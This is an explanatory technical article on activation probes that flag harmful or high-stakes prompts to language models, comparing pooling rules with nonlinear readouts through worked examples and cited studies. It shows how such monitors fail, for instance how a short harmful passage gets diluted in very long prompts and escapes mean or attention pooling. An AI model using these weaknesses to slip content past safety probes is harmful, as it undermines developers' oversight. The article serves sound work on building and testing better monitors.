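# Pooling across tokens versus nonlinear readout in probes for harmful and high-stakes text

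## How a probe turns many tokens into one verdict

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes text. AI developers use probes to flag requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, and content that breaks a platform's rules. A probe leaves the language model unchanged and adds almost nothing to the running cost, because the model already computes the numbers the probe uses. Screening every conversation with a second, equally capable language model could double that cost.

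A probe computes a score from the model's activations at each token, then combines hundreds or thousands of those scores into one verdict. The simplest probe computes each score as a weighted sum of the activations. More elaborate probes often detect harm better. They may replace the weighted sum with a small neural network or combine the scores by a more sophisticated rule, and some published probes do both. Anyone who wants to build a better probe needs to know which change produced the gain.

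### Activations belong to tokens, labels belong to texts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, a vector called the activation. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers, so a 1,000-token prompt produces 1,000 such vectors at every layer. Most probes use a single layer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of this model for *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* after comparing layers on their training data.

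Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each activation, so the activation at token 50 depends only on tokens 1 to 50. The last activation can therefore draw on the whole text, but it may not contain everything a probe needs. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the context reaches each position in compressed and filtered form, and pooling over the sequence can recover signal that no single position retains.

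A person or another model labels whole prompts as harmful or harmless, rather than individual tokens. Labeling each token sensibly would be hard, since most of the words in a request for help with money laundering are innocent on their own. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), for instance, each exchange between a user and a model has one label, 0 or 1, while the probe computes a separate score at every token. Probes like this need a rule for combining the token scores into one verdict.

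### Readout and pooling

Call the activations of a text x₁, …, xₙ. The readout is the function that turns one activation into one score. A linear readout multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a trained weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

sᵢ = w·xᵢ + b

The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. A nonlinear readout is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that computes several weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero and combines the rest. It can respond to a combination of coordinates, such as one being high only while another is low, which no single weighted sum can capture.

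Pooling is the rule that turns many scores, or many vectors, into one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) also divide probes into a transformation at each position followed by pooling, which they call aggregation, and they fit most existing designs into this scheme. A sigmoid function then usually converts the pooled score into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the sigmoid always rises with the score, it never changes which of two texts ranks higher.

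McKenzie and colleagues define six pooling rules on top of a linear readout. The table also includes the multi-head version of attention pooling.

| Pooling rule | Score of the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Maximum | the largest of s₁, …, sₙ |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest value of (sᵢ + … + sᵢ₊ₜ₋₁) / t over all starting positions i, for a window of t tokens |
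| Softmax-weighted | Σᵢ aᵢsᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(sᵢ/φ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/φ) |
| Attention, one head | Σᵢ aᵢ(v·xᵢ), with aᵢ = exp(q·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ) |
| Attention, several heads | the one-head formula computed separately for each pair q, v, then added up |

The lower rows use softmax, which turns arbitrary numbers, called logits, into positive weights that sum to 1. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so a token whose logit is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight. The softmax-weighted rule uses each token's score, divided by a "temperature" φ, as its logit. The rule behaves like the maximum when φ is very low and like the mean when φ is very high. McKenzie and colleagues set φ to 5 and the rolling window to 40 tokens. This rule and those above it are fixed pooling, because they have no trained parameters of their own.

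Attention pooling uses a trained query vector q to set each token's weight and a trained value vector v to set the score that is weighted. The softmax-weighted rule, by contrast, can give a token a large weight only if its score is also high. McKenzie and colleagues plotted both quantities for two example prompts. In one, "money" and "launder" had high values and high query logits, and the probe classified the text as high-stakes. In the other, "jammer" had a high value, but the largest weights went to "research" and "purposes", which had low values, and the probe classified the text as low-stakes.

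The research group EleutherAI traces attention probes to a 2025 paper by Kantamneni and colleagues and describes them as attention with a single learned query. In a language model, every token has its own query and so assigns its own weights to other tokens, whereas a probe computes one logit per token and head. EleutherAI also adds a trained position bias, and if that bias grows without limit towards the end of the text, the attention probe becomes a last-token probe. Kramár and colleagues use the same sum over heads but first pass every activation through an MLP, so their probes combine learned pooling with a nonlinear readout.

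The pooling rules differ little in compute compared with what the language model itself uses. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a mean probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 8,192 arithmetic operations per token and an attention probe needs twice that, while the language model needs roughly 140 billion.

### Linear at every token, nonlinear over the text

With a linear readout, it makes no difference whether one averages the scores or scores the average activation:

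(1/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ + b) = w·((1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ) + b

Papers that seem to describe different probes therefore often describe the same one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) defines mean pooling as scoring every token and averaging the scores, which also gives a heat map of where in the text the score came from. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, average the activations first, so training needs only one vector per text.

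With a nonlinear readout, averaging the token scores is no longer equivalent to scoring the average activation. For example, if two tokens have activations +1 and −1 and the readout squares its input, the average of the scores is 1 but the score of the average is 0. An MLP applied before averaging is therefore a different probe from an MLP applied after it, even if papers call both a "mean-pooled MLP".

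With a maximum, pooling before scoring instead of after can change the result, even when the readout is linear. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) pools the activation vectors before scoring them, and its "max" takes the largest value of each coordinate separately. Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the weights are (1, −1). The token scores are 1 and −1, so the maximum score is 1. The coordinate-wise maximum is (1, 1), which is neither token's activation, and its score is 0.

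A probe that scores each token linearly can still be nonlinear in the text as a whole. If a probe is linear in the whole text, averaging two texts' activations at each position must produce a blend that scores halfway between them. Suppose one text has token scores of 4 and −1 and another has −1 and 4, so their blend has scores of 1.5 and 1.5. Taking the mean gives 1.5 for both texts and for the blend, while taking the maximum gives 4 for both texts but 1.5 for the blend. An attention probe whose query logit is 5 higher for the high-scoring token gives each text 3.97, but it gives the blend 1.5 because the two logits are then equal. The attention probe's value vector is a linear readout of a weighted average of the activations, but the probe as a whole is nonlinear because the weights also depend on the activations. So an attention probe outperforming a mean probe is not by itself evidence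 that harm is encoded nonlinearly at any single token.

One also cannot choose the readout first and the pooling afterwards without loss, because the pooling rule determines which tokens shape the weights during training. Under the mean, every token influences w equally, while under the maximum only the highest-scoring token does. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a small test of changing the pooling rule after training. It fitted directions for truthfulness and sentiment at the last token in three models, then scored texts by the maximum over tokens. Detection got worse in all six cases, by up to 0.10 on truthfulness in AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging the token scores did not worsen detection on sentiment. The experiment did not include directions trained across all positions, so it is evidence against switching rules after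 training but leaves open how well the maximum does when a probe is trained for it.

### Ten harmful tokens in a long prompt

A 1,000-token prompt might contain a harmful request in 10 adjacent tokens somewhere in the middle. A linear readout might give each of those 10 tokens a score of +4 and each of the other 990 a score of −1, while giving every token in a harmless text a score of −0.5. The readout separates the harmful request from the harmless text well, since no token in the harmless text scores near +4.

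The mean of the harmful prompt is (10 × 4 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.95. This is below the harmless text's mean of −0.5, so the probe ranks the harmless text as more harmful, and no threshold can fix that. This is called dilution, where averaging the scores of a few relevant tokens with those of many irrelevant ones hides the signal. Cunningham and colleagues say dilution is why their mean probes did worse on long inputs, where dangerous content may be a tiny fraction of the text. Taking the maximum token score gives the harmful prompt +4, as does taking the highest rolling mean over 10 tokens. With a 40-token window, the highest mean is only 0.25, because the window also includes 30 ordinary tokens.

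An attention probe could have a value vector that gives these same scores and a query that gives the 10 harmful tokens logits 5 higher than the rest. Each harmful token would then have e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of an ordinary one. Together the 10 would have 1,484 / (1,484 + 990), or 60%, of the total weight, and the text would score 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.0. The softmax-weighted rule gives the same result at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 5, the gap of 5 between the scores becomes a gap of 1 between the logits, and the text scores −0.87, only slightly above the mean.

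If the prompt grows to 100,000 ordinary tokens and the harmful passage stays the same, the attention score falls to −0.93, because the passage's 10 tokens still have a total weight of 1,484 while the ordinary tokens now total 100,000.

| Pooling rule | 990 ordinary tokens | 100,000 ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last token (passage not at the end) | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |
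| Maximum of rolling means, 10 tokens | 4 | 4 |
| Softmax-weighted, temperature 5 | −0.87 | −1.00 |
| Attention, logits 5 higher | 2.0 | −0.93 |

The harmless text scores −0.5 under every rule. The attention probe ranks the harmful prompt above it until there are about 13,400 ordinary tokens, and beyond that it fails in the same way as the mean. (The last-token row is too pessimistic for a real model, where the final activation may carry some trace of the passage. The example holds the token scores fixed to isolate the pooling.)

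This decay is a general property of softmax. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the logits stay within a fixed range, every token's weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens, n, grows. If the highest and lowest logits differ by δ, no token's weight can exceed e^δ / n. They call functions such as the maximum "sharp" because their value depends on a constant number of inputs however many there are, whereas the average depends on all of them. Softmax can approximate sharp functions only up to some text length.

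To keep the same share of its weight on the relevant tokens as a text gets longer, a probe needs a gap between the logits that grows with the logarithm of the length, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives for the case of two logit levels. In the example, keeping 60% of the weight on the 10 tokens takes a gap of 5 among 990 ordinary tokens and 9.6 among 100,000. A gap of 9.6 is possible. When Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two of Google's Gemma models, the spread of logits averaged 5.7 and 5.8 across attention heads, and reached 14.8 and 32.7 in individual heads. Those heads are inside language models, and a probe's may differ. But training on short texts does little to teach a probe a larger gap than those texts require.

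### What the maximum costs

The maximum looks best in the example because harmless tokens can't dilute it and the scores have no noise. Real token scores are noisy, so the more tokens a harmless text has, the higher its maximum score tends to be.

Suppose the scatter is independent from token to token and follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A formula from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, gives the expected largest of n such values as about (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴. This is 3.2 for 1,000 tokens and 4.4 for 100,000. The textbook shortcut √(2 ln n) gives 3.7 and 4.8. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, advise against the shortcut because it overestimates in this way. Their numerical values, 3.85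 for n = 10,000 and 4.86 for n = 1,000,000, fit the newer formula.

With this scatter added, the harmless text that averages −0.5 has an expected maximum of 2.7 at 1,000 tokens and 3.9 at 100,000. The noise also raises the expected maximum of the harmful passage's 10 tokens, to about 5.5. The maximum therefore still tends to rank the texts correctly, but the margin shrinks from 2.8 to 1.7 as the harmless text gets longer.

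A fixed threshold performs worse on longer texts than the margin suggests. If 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts exceed it, a text 100 times as long stays below it only if all 100 stretches of 1,000 tokens do. The probability of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the probe flags 63% of harmless texts of this length. Returning to 1% requires raising the threshold from about 4.3 to 5.2 standard deviations above the average, which makes the probe miss more low-scoring harmful passages. In real text, neighbouring activations share context, so there are fewer independent chances to exceed the threshold than there are tokens, and the required threshold should rise more slowly with length. But it could rise faster if extreme scores are more common than in a normal distribution.

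Taking the highest rolling mean is a compromise between averaging all the tokens and taking the highest single score. Averaging 10 independent scores cuts the standard deviation to 0.32, so the highest window in pure noise is expected to stay within about 1.0 of the average at 1,000 tokens and 1.4 at 100,000. The harmful passage still scores 4 if it fills the window, but a single harmful token at +4 with nine ordinary neighbours averages −0.5, level with the harmless text. Kramár and colleagues found both missed attacks and false alarms in very long prompts to Google's Gemini.

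### Measuring the errors

A probe's output becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts the probe flags, but raises the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful texts it misses. Harmful requests are rare in most deployments, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than catches. If 100 prompts in a million are harmful, a rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 catches. Some researchers, including McKenzie and colleagues, therefore report the share of harmful texts caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

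AUROC measures a probe's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one, which equals the area under the curve that plots the share of harmful texts caught against the false positive rate. Its weakness is that it weights all false positive rates equally. For example, a probe that scores 90% of harmful texts above every harmless text and the other 10% below them all has an AUROC of 0.9 and can catch 90% of harmful texts with no false positives. A probe that scores 10% of harmless texts above every harmful text and the rest below them all also has an AUROC of 0.9, but it catches no harmful texts until it has flagged 10% of the harmless ones.

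Cunningham and colleagues therefore use log-space AUROC, which measures the area under the curve with the false positive rate on a logarithmic axis, here from 0.1% to 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The two imaginary probes would score 0.9 and 0 as shares of the largest possible area. The catch rate at a single false positive rate would also distinguish them, but Cunningham and colleagues found that measure too noisy.

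All these figures depend on which harmless texts are in the test. A hard negative is a harmless text that resembles a harmful one. One example from Kramár and colleagues' data is a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax exploited a software flaw. Cunningham and colleagues' harmless test set contained many hard negatives, and they expected false positive rates on it to be significantly higher than on typical user traffic.

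## Telling a pooling gain from a nonlinear-readout gain

Complex probes may outperform linear ones mostly because they pool better across tokens. If so, a weighted sum of the values in each token's activation already separates harmful tokens from ordinary ones, and the complex probe improves on it by giving the harmful tokens more influence on the final score. Alternatively, the gain may come from the nonlinear readout. In that case, a single token's activation encodes harm in a form that no weighted sum can extract, so better pooling of linear scores would not recover it.

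If a complex probe changes both the pooling and the readout, as the attention probes of Kramár and colleagues do, either change could explain a gain over a linear probe. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* compares linear, softmax and attention probes with a rolling-window attention probe, in which a two-layer MLP with 100 hidden units replaces the linear token score. If the rolling-window probe does better, the window, the attention weights and the MLP could each be the reason.

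Even changing only the pooling or only the readout does not always show whether a gain comes from pooling across tokens or from nonlinearity. A nonlinear readout can partly substitute for pooling, and learned pooling can combine features in ways that resemble a nonlinear readout.

### One label for a bag of items

Researchers in multiple-instance learning studied a very similar problem before anyone used probes to detect harmful text. Their training data are bags of items, where each bag has a known label but the labels of its items are hidden. The standard assumption is that a bag is positive if at least one item is, so the bag's label is the maximum of its item labels. In medical imaging, a typical case, a pathologist marks a whole slide as malignant without marking the cancerous patches.

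In multiple-instance learning terms, a text with one harmfulness label, like the exchanges in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), is a bag of tokens. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) explicitly applies multiple-instance learning to activations to classify statements as true, false or neither. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the tokens before "Latvia" can't show whether the claim is true. The method first trains a linear classifier on whole bags. It then labels the highest-scoring tokens in the positive bags as positive and trains a second linear classifier on the relabelled tokens. Both classifiers are linear, so the added complexity is only in how tokens are selected.

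Multiple-instance learning fits text imperfectly. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) assumes that the items in a bag are unordered and independent, but each token's activation depends on all earlier tokens. A request can also be harmful because it combines two phrases that are harmless apart, which breaks the rule that a positive bag must contain at least one positive item.

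Ilse and colleagues distinguish two places to pool. A network can score each item and pool the scores, or it can turn each item into a vector, pool the vectors and classify the result. They tested both on bags of about 10 images of handwritten digits, where a bag was positive if it contained a 9. These are some of their AUROC results for different numbers of training bags:

| What the network pools | 50 bags | 100 bags | 500 bags |
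|---|---|---|---|
| Item scores, mean | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.712 |
| Item scores, maximum | 0.553 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Item vectors, mean | 0.695 | 0.841 | 0.984 |
| Item vectors, maximum | 0.713 | 0.914 | 0.986 |
| Item vectors, attention | 0.768 | 0.948 | 0.986 |

The two networks that use the mean have the same layers and differ only in whether the sigmoid comes before or after the average, since averaging before or after a weighted sum gives the same result. If the sigmoid comes before, each image contributes a number between 0 and 1, so a single 9 among ten images can raise the average by at most 0.1. If it comes after, the nonlinear layers that process each image can learn to give the 9 a score of +50 and each of the others −1, so that the 9 alone determines the classification.

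With 500 bags, a plain mean over nonlinear item vectors did as well as the maximum or attention. With 100 bags, it did much worse than attention, so the nonlinear layers needed more data to make up for the cruder pooling. An advantage for learned pooling in a small training set might therefore shrink in a larger one. These bag counts don't carry over to probes, though, because the networks learned their image features from scratch, while a probe starts from the activations of an already trained model.

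### How a sum imitates other pooling rules

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved a general result about functions that ignore the order of their inputs. Under certain conditions, every such function has the form

f(X) = ρ(Σᵢ φ(xᵢ))

where φ transforms each item separately and ρ, the outer function, transforms the sum. In a probe, φ could be an MLP at each token and ρ a second small network after the sum.

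Zaheer and colleagues proved the exact form for items from a countable universe, and for continuous functions of a fixed number M of items that are numbers between 0 and 1. For vectors, such as activations, they proved that the form can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, again for a fixed number of items and within a bounded region.

The countable case has little practical use. Its proof encodes the whole set in the digits of one number, and Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, showed that this requires functions too discontinuous for a neural network to compute. They proved that with continuous functions, the sum needs at least M dimensions for the form to represent every continuous function of M items. When they trained networks to predict the median of a set, the number of dimensions needed grew roughly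 in line with the size of the set but stayed below M.

Approximating one particular pooling rule can be much easier. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, give the example of the maximum, which needs M dimensions for an exact match but only one for a close approximation:

max(s₁, …, sₙ) ≈ (1/a) ln Σᵢ exp(a·sᵢ)

The approximation is never too low, and it is too high by at most (ln n)/a, which is 0.69 for 1,000 tokens and a = 10. Not every function can be approximated this way. For the function that sorts the items and then alternately adds and subtracts them, a sum with fewer than M dimensions does no better in the worst case than a constant guess.

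Attention also fits this form, as Ilse and colleagues point out. One head can be written as two sums, Σᵢ exp(q·xᵢ)(v·xᵢ) and Σᵢ exp(q·xᵢ), and an outer function that divides the first by the second. Last-token pooling and rolling means depend on token order, so the theorem covers them only if the activations encode each token's position.

The mean-pooled MLP probe that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline computes one number per token and averages these numbers, with no outer network. It can still rank texts of equal length almost as the maximum would if its MLP approximates exp(a·sᵢ) at each token. Leaving out the logarithm in the formula above does not change the ranking, because the logarithm always rises with its input.

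### A ReLU that selects tokens

The ReLU, the step in an MLP that sets negative numbers to zero, is much simpler than the exponential and can also select tokens. Suppose each text has 100 tokens, and the harmful texts contain 5 harmful ones. A linear readout gives each harmful token a score of +4 and each ordinary token a score that depends on the text's topic, −0.5 in some texts and −2 in others.

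| Text | Background score | Mean of the scores | Mean after a ReLU on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −0.5 | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Harmful | −2 | −1.70 | 0.20 |
| Harmless | −0.5 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Harmless | −2 | −2.00 | 0 |

The plain mean ranks one harmful text below one harmless text, the same failure as in the 1,000-token example. The ReLU removes the background, so both harmful texts score above both harmless ones.

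An MLP with one hidden unit can compute this function, and it would beat the linear probe here. It projects each activation onto the same direction w, and the ReLU never reverses the order of two tokens. It does better only because it stops ordinary tokens from cancelling the harmful ones. A mean-pooled MLP can therefore beat a mean-pooled linear probe even when harm is encoded perfectly linearly at every token.

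The ReLU only partly fixes dilution, because the mean still divides by the length of the text. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the same 5 harmful tokens give an average of 0.002, while a harmless text of that length in which 1% of the tokens score +1 averages 0.01, which is higher. A higher threshold inside the ReLU would zero out the +1 tokens, as long as the harmful tokens still exceed it.

An MLP applied to the average activation cannot select tokens, because averaging has already merged them. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) compares such a probe with logistic regression on the average activation, softmax-weighted token scores and learned attention, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Learned attention gave the strongest safety probe, averaged over three random training seeds. So a nonlinear readout of the average did not make up for weighting all tokens equally, but an MLP at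 each token might have done better.

### Features at two tokens and features at one

Attention can also make one token's contribution to the score depend on the other tokens, which no average of single-token scores can do. Suppose that in a 10-token text, "detonator" has a value of 4 and a query logit of 3, while the other nine words each have a value of −1 and a logit of 0. The attention probe gives "detonator" 69% of the weight, and the text scores 2.5. If one of the nine words is replaced with "museum", which also has a value of −1 but has a logit of 5, most of the weight moves to "museum" and the score falls to −0.4.

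In a text without "detonator", the same replacement changes nothing, because every value is −1. The effect of one word therefore depends on whether another is present. But if a probe averages single-token scores, whether linear or nonlinear, swapping one activation for another shifts the average by the same amount whatever the other tokens are. Wagstaff and colleagues illustrate this limitation with the ingredients of a meal, where judging each one separately cannot show that garlic and vanilla clash. A function applied after the sum could learn to detect the clash, but an averaged score no longer contains the detail needed to detect it.

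Pooling rules other than attention can also combine tokens in this way. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) describes a detector for false statements made by language models. The detector computes many ReLU features at each token, takes the maximum of each feature over the text, and adds up these maxima with trained weights. Different features can reach their maximum at different tokens. The language model itself also combines tokens. Its activation at "detonator" can reflect an earlier "museum", so a single-token readout might still pick up the combination.

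These differences between pooling rules disappear on a one-token input. The softmax of a single logit is always 1, so the attention formula in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* reduces to v·x, which is a linear probe. With several heads, the value vectors add up, so the probe is still linear.

A linear attention probe therefore cannot compute an exclusive-or of two features on one token. Let f and g be features that are each 0 or 1, and suppose that a token is harmful when exactly one of them is present. A linear readout gives these scores:

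| f | g | Harmful? | Linear score | MLP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | b | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ + b | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ + b | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ + b | 0 |

The two harmful scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the two harmless ones, so no choice of weights can make both harmful cases score above both harmless ones. An MLP with two hidden units can separate them by computing ReLU(f − g) + ReLU(g − f). If harm had this structure at single tokens, the rival hypothesis would be right and no reweighting of linear scores would help.

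### Comparisons that separate the explanations

Five comparisons can help to separate the two sources of a gain.

| Comparison | What a gain shows |
|---|---|
| Same trained weights, with the pooling rule swapped at test time | Pooling helps, since the readout is identical |
| Same pooling, with a linear and an MLP readout | The MLP helps, but possibly by selecting tokens |
| Two-by-two grid of linear or MLP readout with simple or learned pooling | Whether each change still helps once the other is in place |
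| Linear and MLP readouts on one-token inputs | The nonlinear readout helps, since there is nothing to pool |
| Learned token weights frozen, with both readouts refitted | The nonlinear readout helps even when the token weights are the same |

Kramár and colleagues include a probe that is trained with mean pooling but at test time takes the maximum of a moving average that favours recent tokens. If changing the pooling rule in this way produces a gain, the result is easy to interpret. A lack of gain is harder to interpret because the weights may suit only the rule used in training.

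For the second comparison, it matters whether the MLP runs before or after averaging over tokens. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tests linear and MLP probes for identifying important reasoning steps, both on activations already averaged over tokens. An MLP that used all layers did best for most models and datasets. Token selection cannot explain that result, but generous tuning might, because the MLP was tried in four sizes and the reported accuracy was the best from any point in training. If the MLP instead runs on each token before averaging, a gain could come from the ReLU effect described above.

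The full grid helps with this ambiguity. Suppose a linear probe has an AUROC of 0.80 with the mean and 0.90 with attention, while an MLP probe has 0.90 with the mean. If the MLP with attention also scores 0.90, the two changes probably fixed the same problem, and the MLP was selecting tokens. If it scores 0.97, the MLP adds something that attention over linear scores does not. *D²-Monitor* (2026) uses a larger grid, with linear and MLP probes each under three pooling rules, but it pools over the steps in which a diffusion language model refines its text rather than over tokens.

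The cleanest test of the readout is to fit a linear and a nonlinear readout to a single token's activation from each text, such as the last, because there is then nothing to pool. The result applies only to the chosen position, however. Harm could be linearly readable at the last token but only nonlinearly readable in the middle of a request, or the reverse.

Freezing the token weights extends the test to whole texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, did something similar while studying whether attention weights explain a classifier's decisions. They trained a recurrent network with attention, froze its token weights and used them in a small MLP that processed each word separately. They compared these weights with equal weights and with weights that the MLP learned for itself. The scores are F1, which combines the share of positives found with the share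 of alarms that are correct:

| Task | Average tokens | Equal weights | MLP's own weights | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, from hospital records | 1,858 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 |
| Type of anemia, from hospital records | 2,188 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 179 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 19 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 |

Every column uses the same kind of readout, so the gains come from the token weights. The gains were largest on the diabetes records and smallest on single sentences, but length alone does not determine how much pooling matters, since the anemia records are longer than the diabetes records and gained far less. Wiegreffe and Pinter also dropped two news datasets on which attention barely improved on equal weights, reasoning that a task that does not need attention cannot be used to test it.

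To test a probe's readout, a researcher would reverse this design by keeping the frozen weights and fitting a linear readout and an MLP to the same weighted tokens. As *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* notes, an attention probe learns its pooling jointly with its linear classifier, so its weights may be larger on tokens that a linear readout classifies well, which could bias the result. Repeating the test with weights learned alongside an MLP would check for this bias.

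These comparisons need matched optimisers, parameter counts and seeds, because better training, more capacity or a lucky starting point can produce a gain unrelated to pooling or nonlinearity. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) trains its mean and last-token probes for 200 passes through the data but its rolling and attention probes for only one. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), the probe with learned pooling has about 30 times as many parameters as the one with direct pooling. *Error Understanding in Program Code* (2026) is more careful, tuning the training settings separately for each pooling rule and using five seeds. Max pooling beat both mean and attention pooling on every seed, by about 0.01 in F1.

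## Attention probes on ordinary text classification

The first attention probe for language-model activations was a baseline in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) improve probing. The baseline was meant to make that comparison fairer. An SAE is a network that re-expresses an activation as thousands of features, called latents, most of which are zero at any one token. Researchers hope each latent stands for one recognisable concept, so that a probe needs only a few of them.

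Researchers had already used attention pooling to probe frozen vision models, as *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) describes.

### A fairer baseline for sparse autoencoders

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. Their main experiments used layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B and only the last token of each text, so the comparison tests the readout without any pooling. They tried five methods on the raw activations, including logistic regression, which is linear, and MLPs with one to three hidden layers. Logistic regression had the highest AUROC on more datasets than any other method. But the training sets had at most 1,024 examples, and an MLP might gain more from larger ones.

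SAE probes beat these baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small SAE advantage on synthetic bioweapons data, but they had taken the maximum of each latent over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used this method, their SAE probes beat the baselines 19.6% of the time, but the SAE probes now used every token while the baselines still used only the last.

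Anthropic's baseline also pooled across tokens, by taking the maximum of each activation coordinate. Kantamneni and colleagues considered that a weak method because single coordinates are unlikely to be meaningful on their own. They instead trained a one-head attention probe and used validation data to choose between last-token and pooled versions of both kinds of probe. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The paper mentions 60 randomly chosen datasets, but its results table lists 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Most of the extra wins therefore came from pooling rather than from the SAE. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the two lead researchers write that promising SAE results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

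The same table also allows a direct comparison of the attention probe with logistic regression on the last token. Both use a linear readout. Attention did better on 18 datasets and worse on 21, and the two tied on 7. Its average AUROC was only about 0.006 higher, but some individual differences were large:

| What the probe predicts | Last token | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.872 |
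| Whether a text is hate speech | 0.722 | 0.812 |
| Whether a tweet expresses sadness | 0.710 | 0.777 |
| Whether a person is a politician | 0.981 | 0.954 |
| Whether a person is a singer | 0.959 | 0.928 |

The last two datasets come from Neurons in a Haystack, a 2023 collection by Gurnee and colleagues. Ten of the 46 datasets are from this collection, and attention probes did worse than last-token probes on all ten.

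### Eight heads and a position bias

Kramár and colleagues credit the multi-head version to Shabalin and Belrose of EleutherAI, whose code, *attention-probes*, dates from June to August 2025. In that code, each head has a trained position bias β that adds β·i to the logit of the token at position i, so a positive β favours the end of the text over the beginning.

They tested the probes on two small Google models, using layers 6, 12 and 17 of Gemma 2B and layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B. Their datasets came from two collections. The first, MOSAIC, consists of the 11 datasets in the code for *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025). These include customer questions to a bank, news topics, product reviews, biographies, computer code and jailbreak prompts. From the second, Neurons in a Haystack, they used only the datasets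 with one label per text.

EleutherAI held out 20% of each dataset for testing and used five-fold cross-validation on the rest to choose among four strengths of weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. The value vectors started at random values and the queries at zero. *ReLope* (2026) points out, for a similar probe, that a query near zero gives all tokens nearly equal weight, so training starts close to mean pooling.

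The mean and last-token probes trained for 2,000 steps with an optimiser called LBFGS, and the attention probes for 500 steps with another, AdamW. EleutherAI reported the accuracies as scatter plots, which show how often one probe beat another more clearly than by how much:

| Comparison | MOSAIC | Neurons in a Haystack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean against last token | Mean usually better | Last token usually better |
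| One head against mean | Mixed | One head better |
| Eight heads against mean | Eight heads mostly better | Not reported |
| Eight heads against last token | Not reported | Mixed |

On MOSAIC, going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight.

Neither fixed pooling rule was best on both collections, and attention roughly matched the better one on each. That helps when you don't know in advance where in a text the signal lies, but it is a weaker result than a general advantage over fixed pooling. EleutherAI also concluded that attention probes are mostly comparable to the better of the two fixed rules.

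The MOSAIC result also bears on Gallifant and colleagues' report that SAE features outperform probes on ordinary activations. They summed the SAE features over all tokens but took the activations only from the last token. If mean probes usually beat last-token probes on such data, pooling could also explain some of the SAE features' advantage.

### When better training looks like better pooling

EleutherAI also trained the mean probes with AdamW, which gave worse results than LBFGS. AdamW follows the slope of the training loss, adjusting the step size for each weight. LBFGS also estimates how the slope changes, which often lets it reach the minimum of a smooth problem in far fewer steps.

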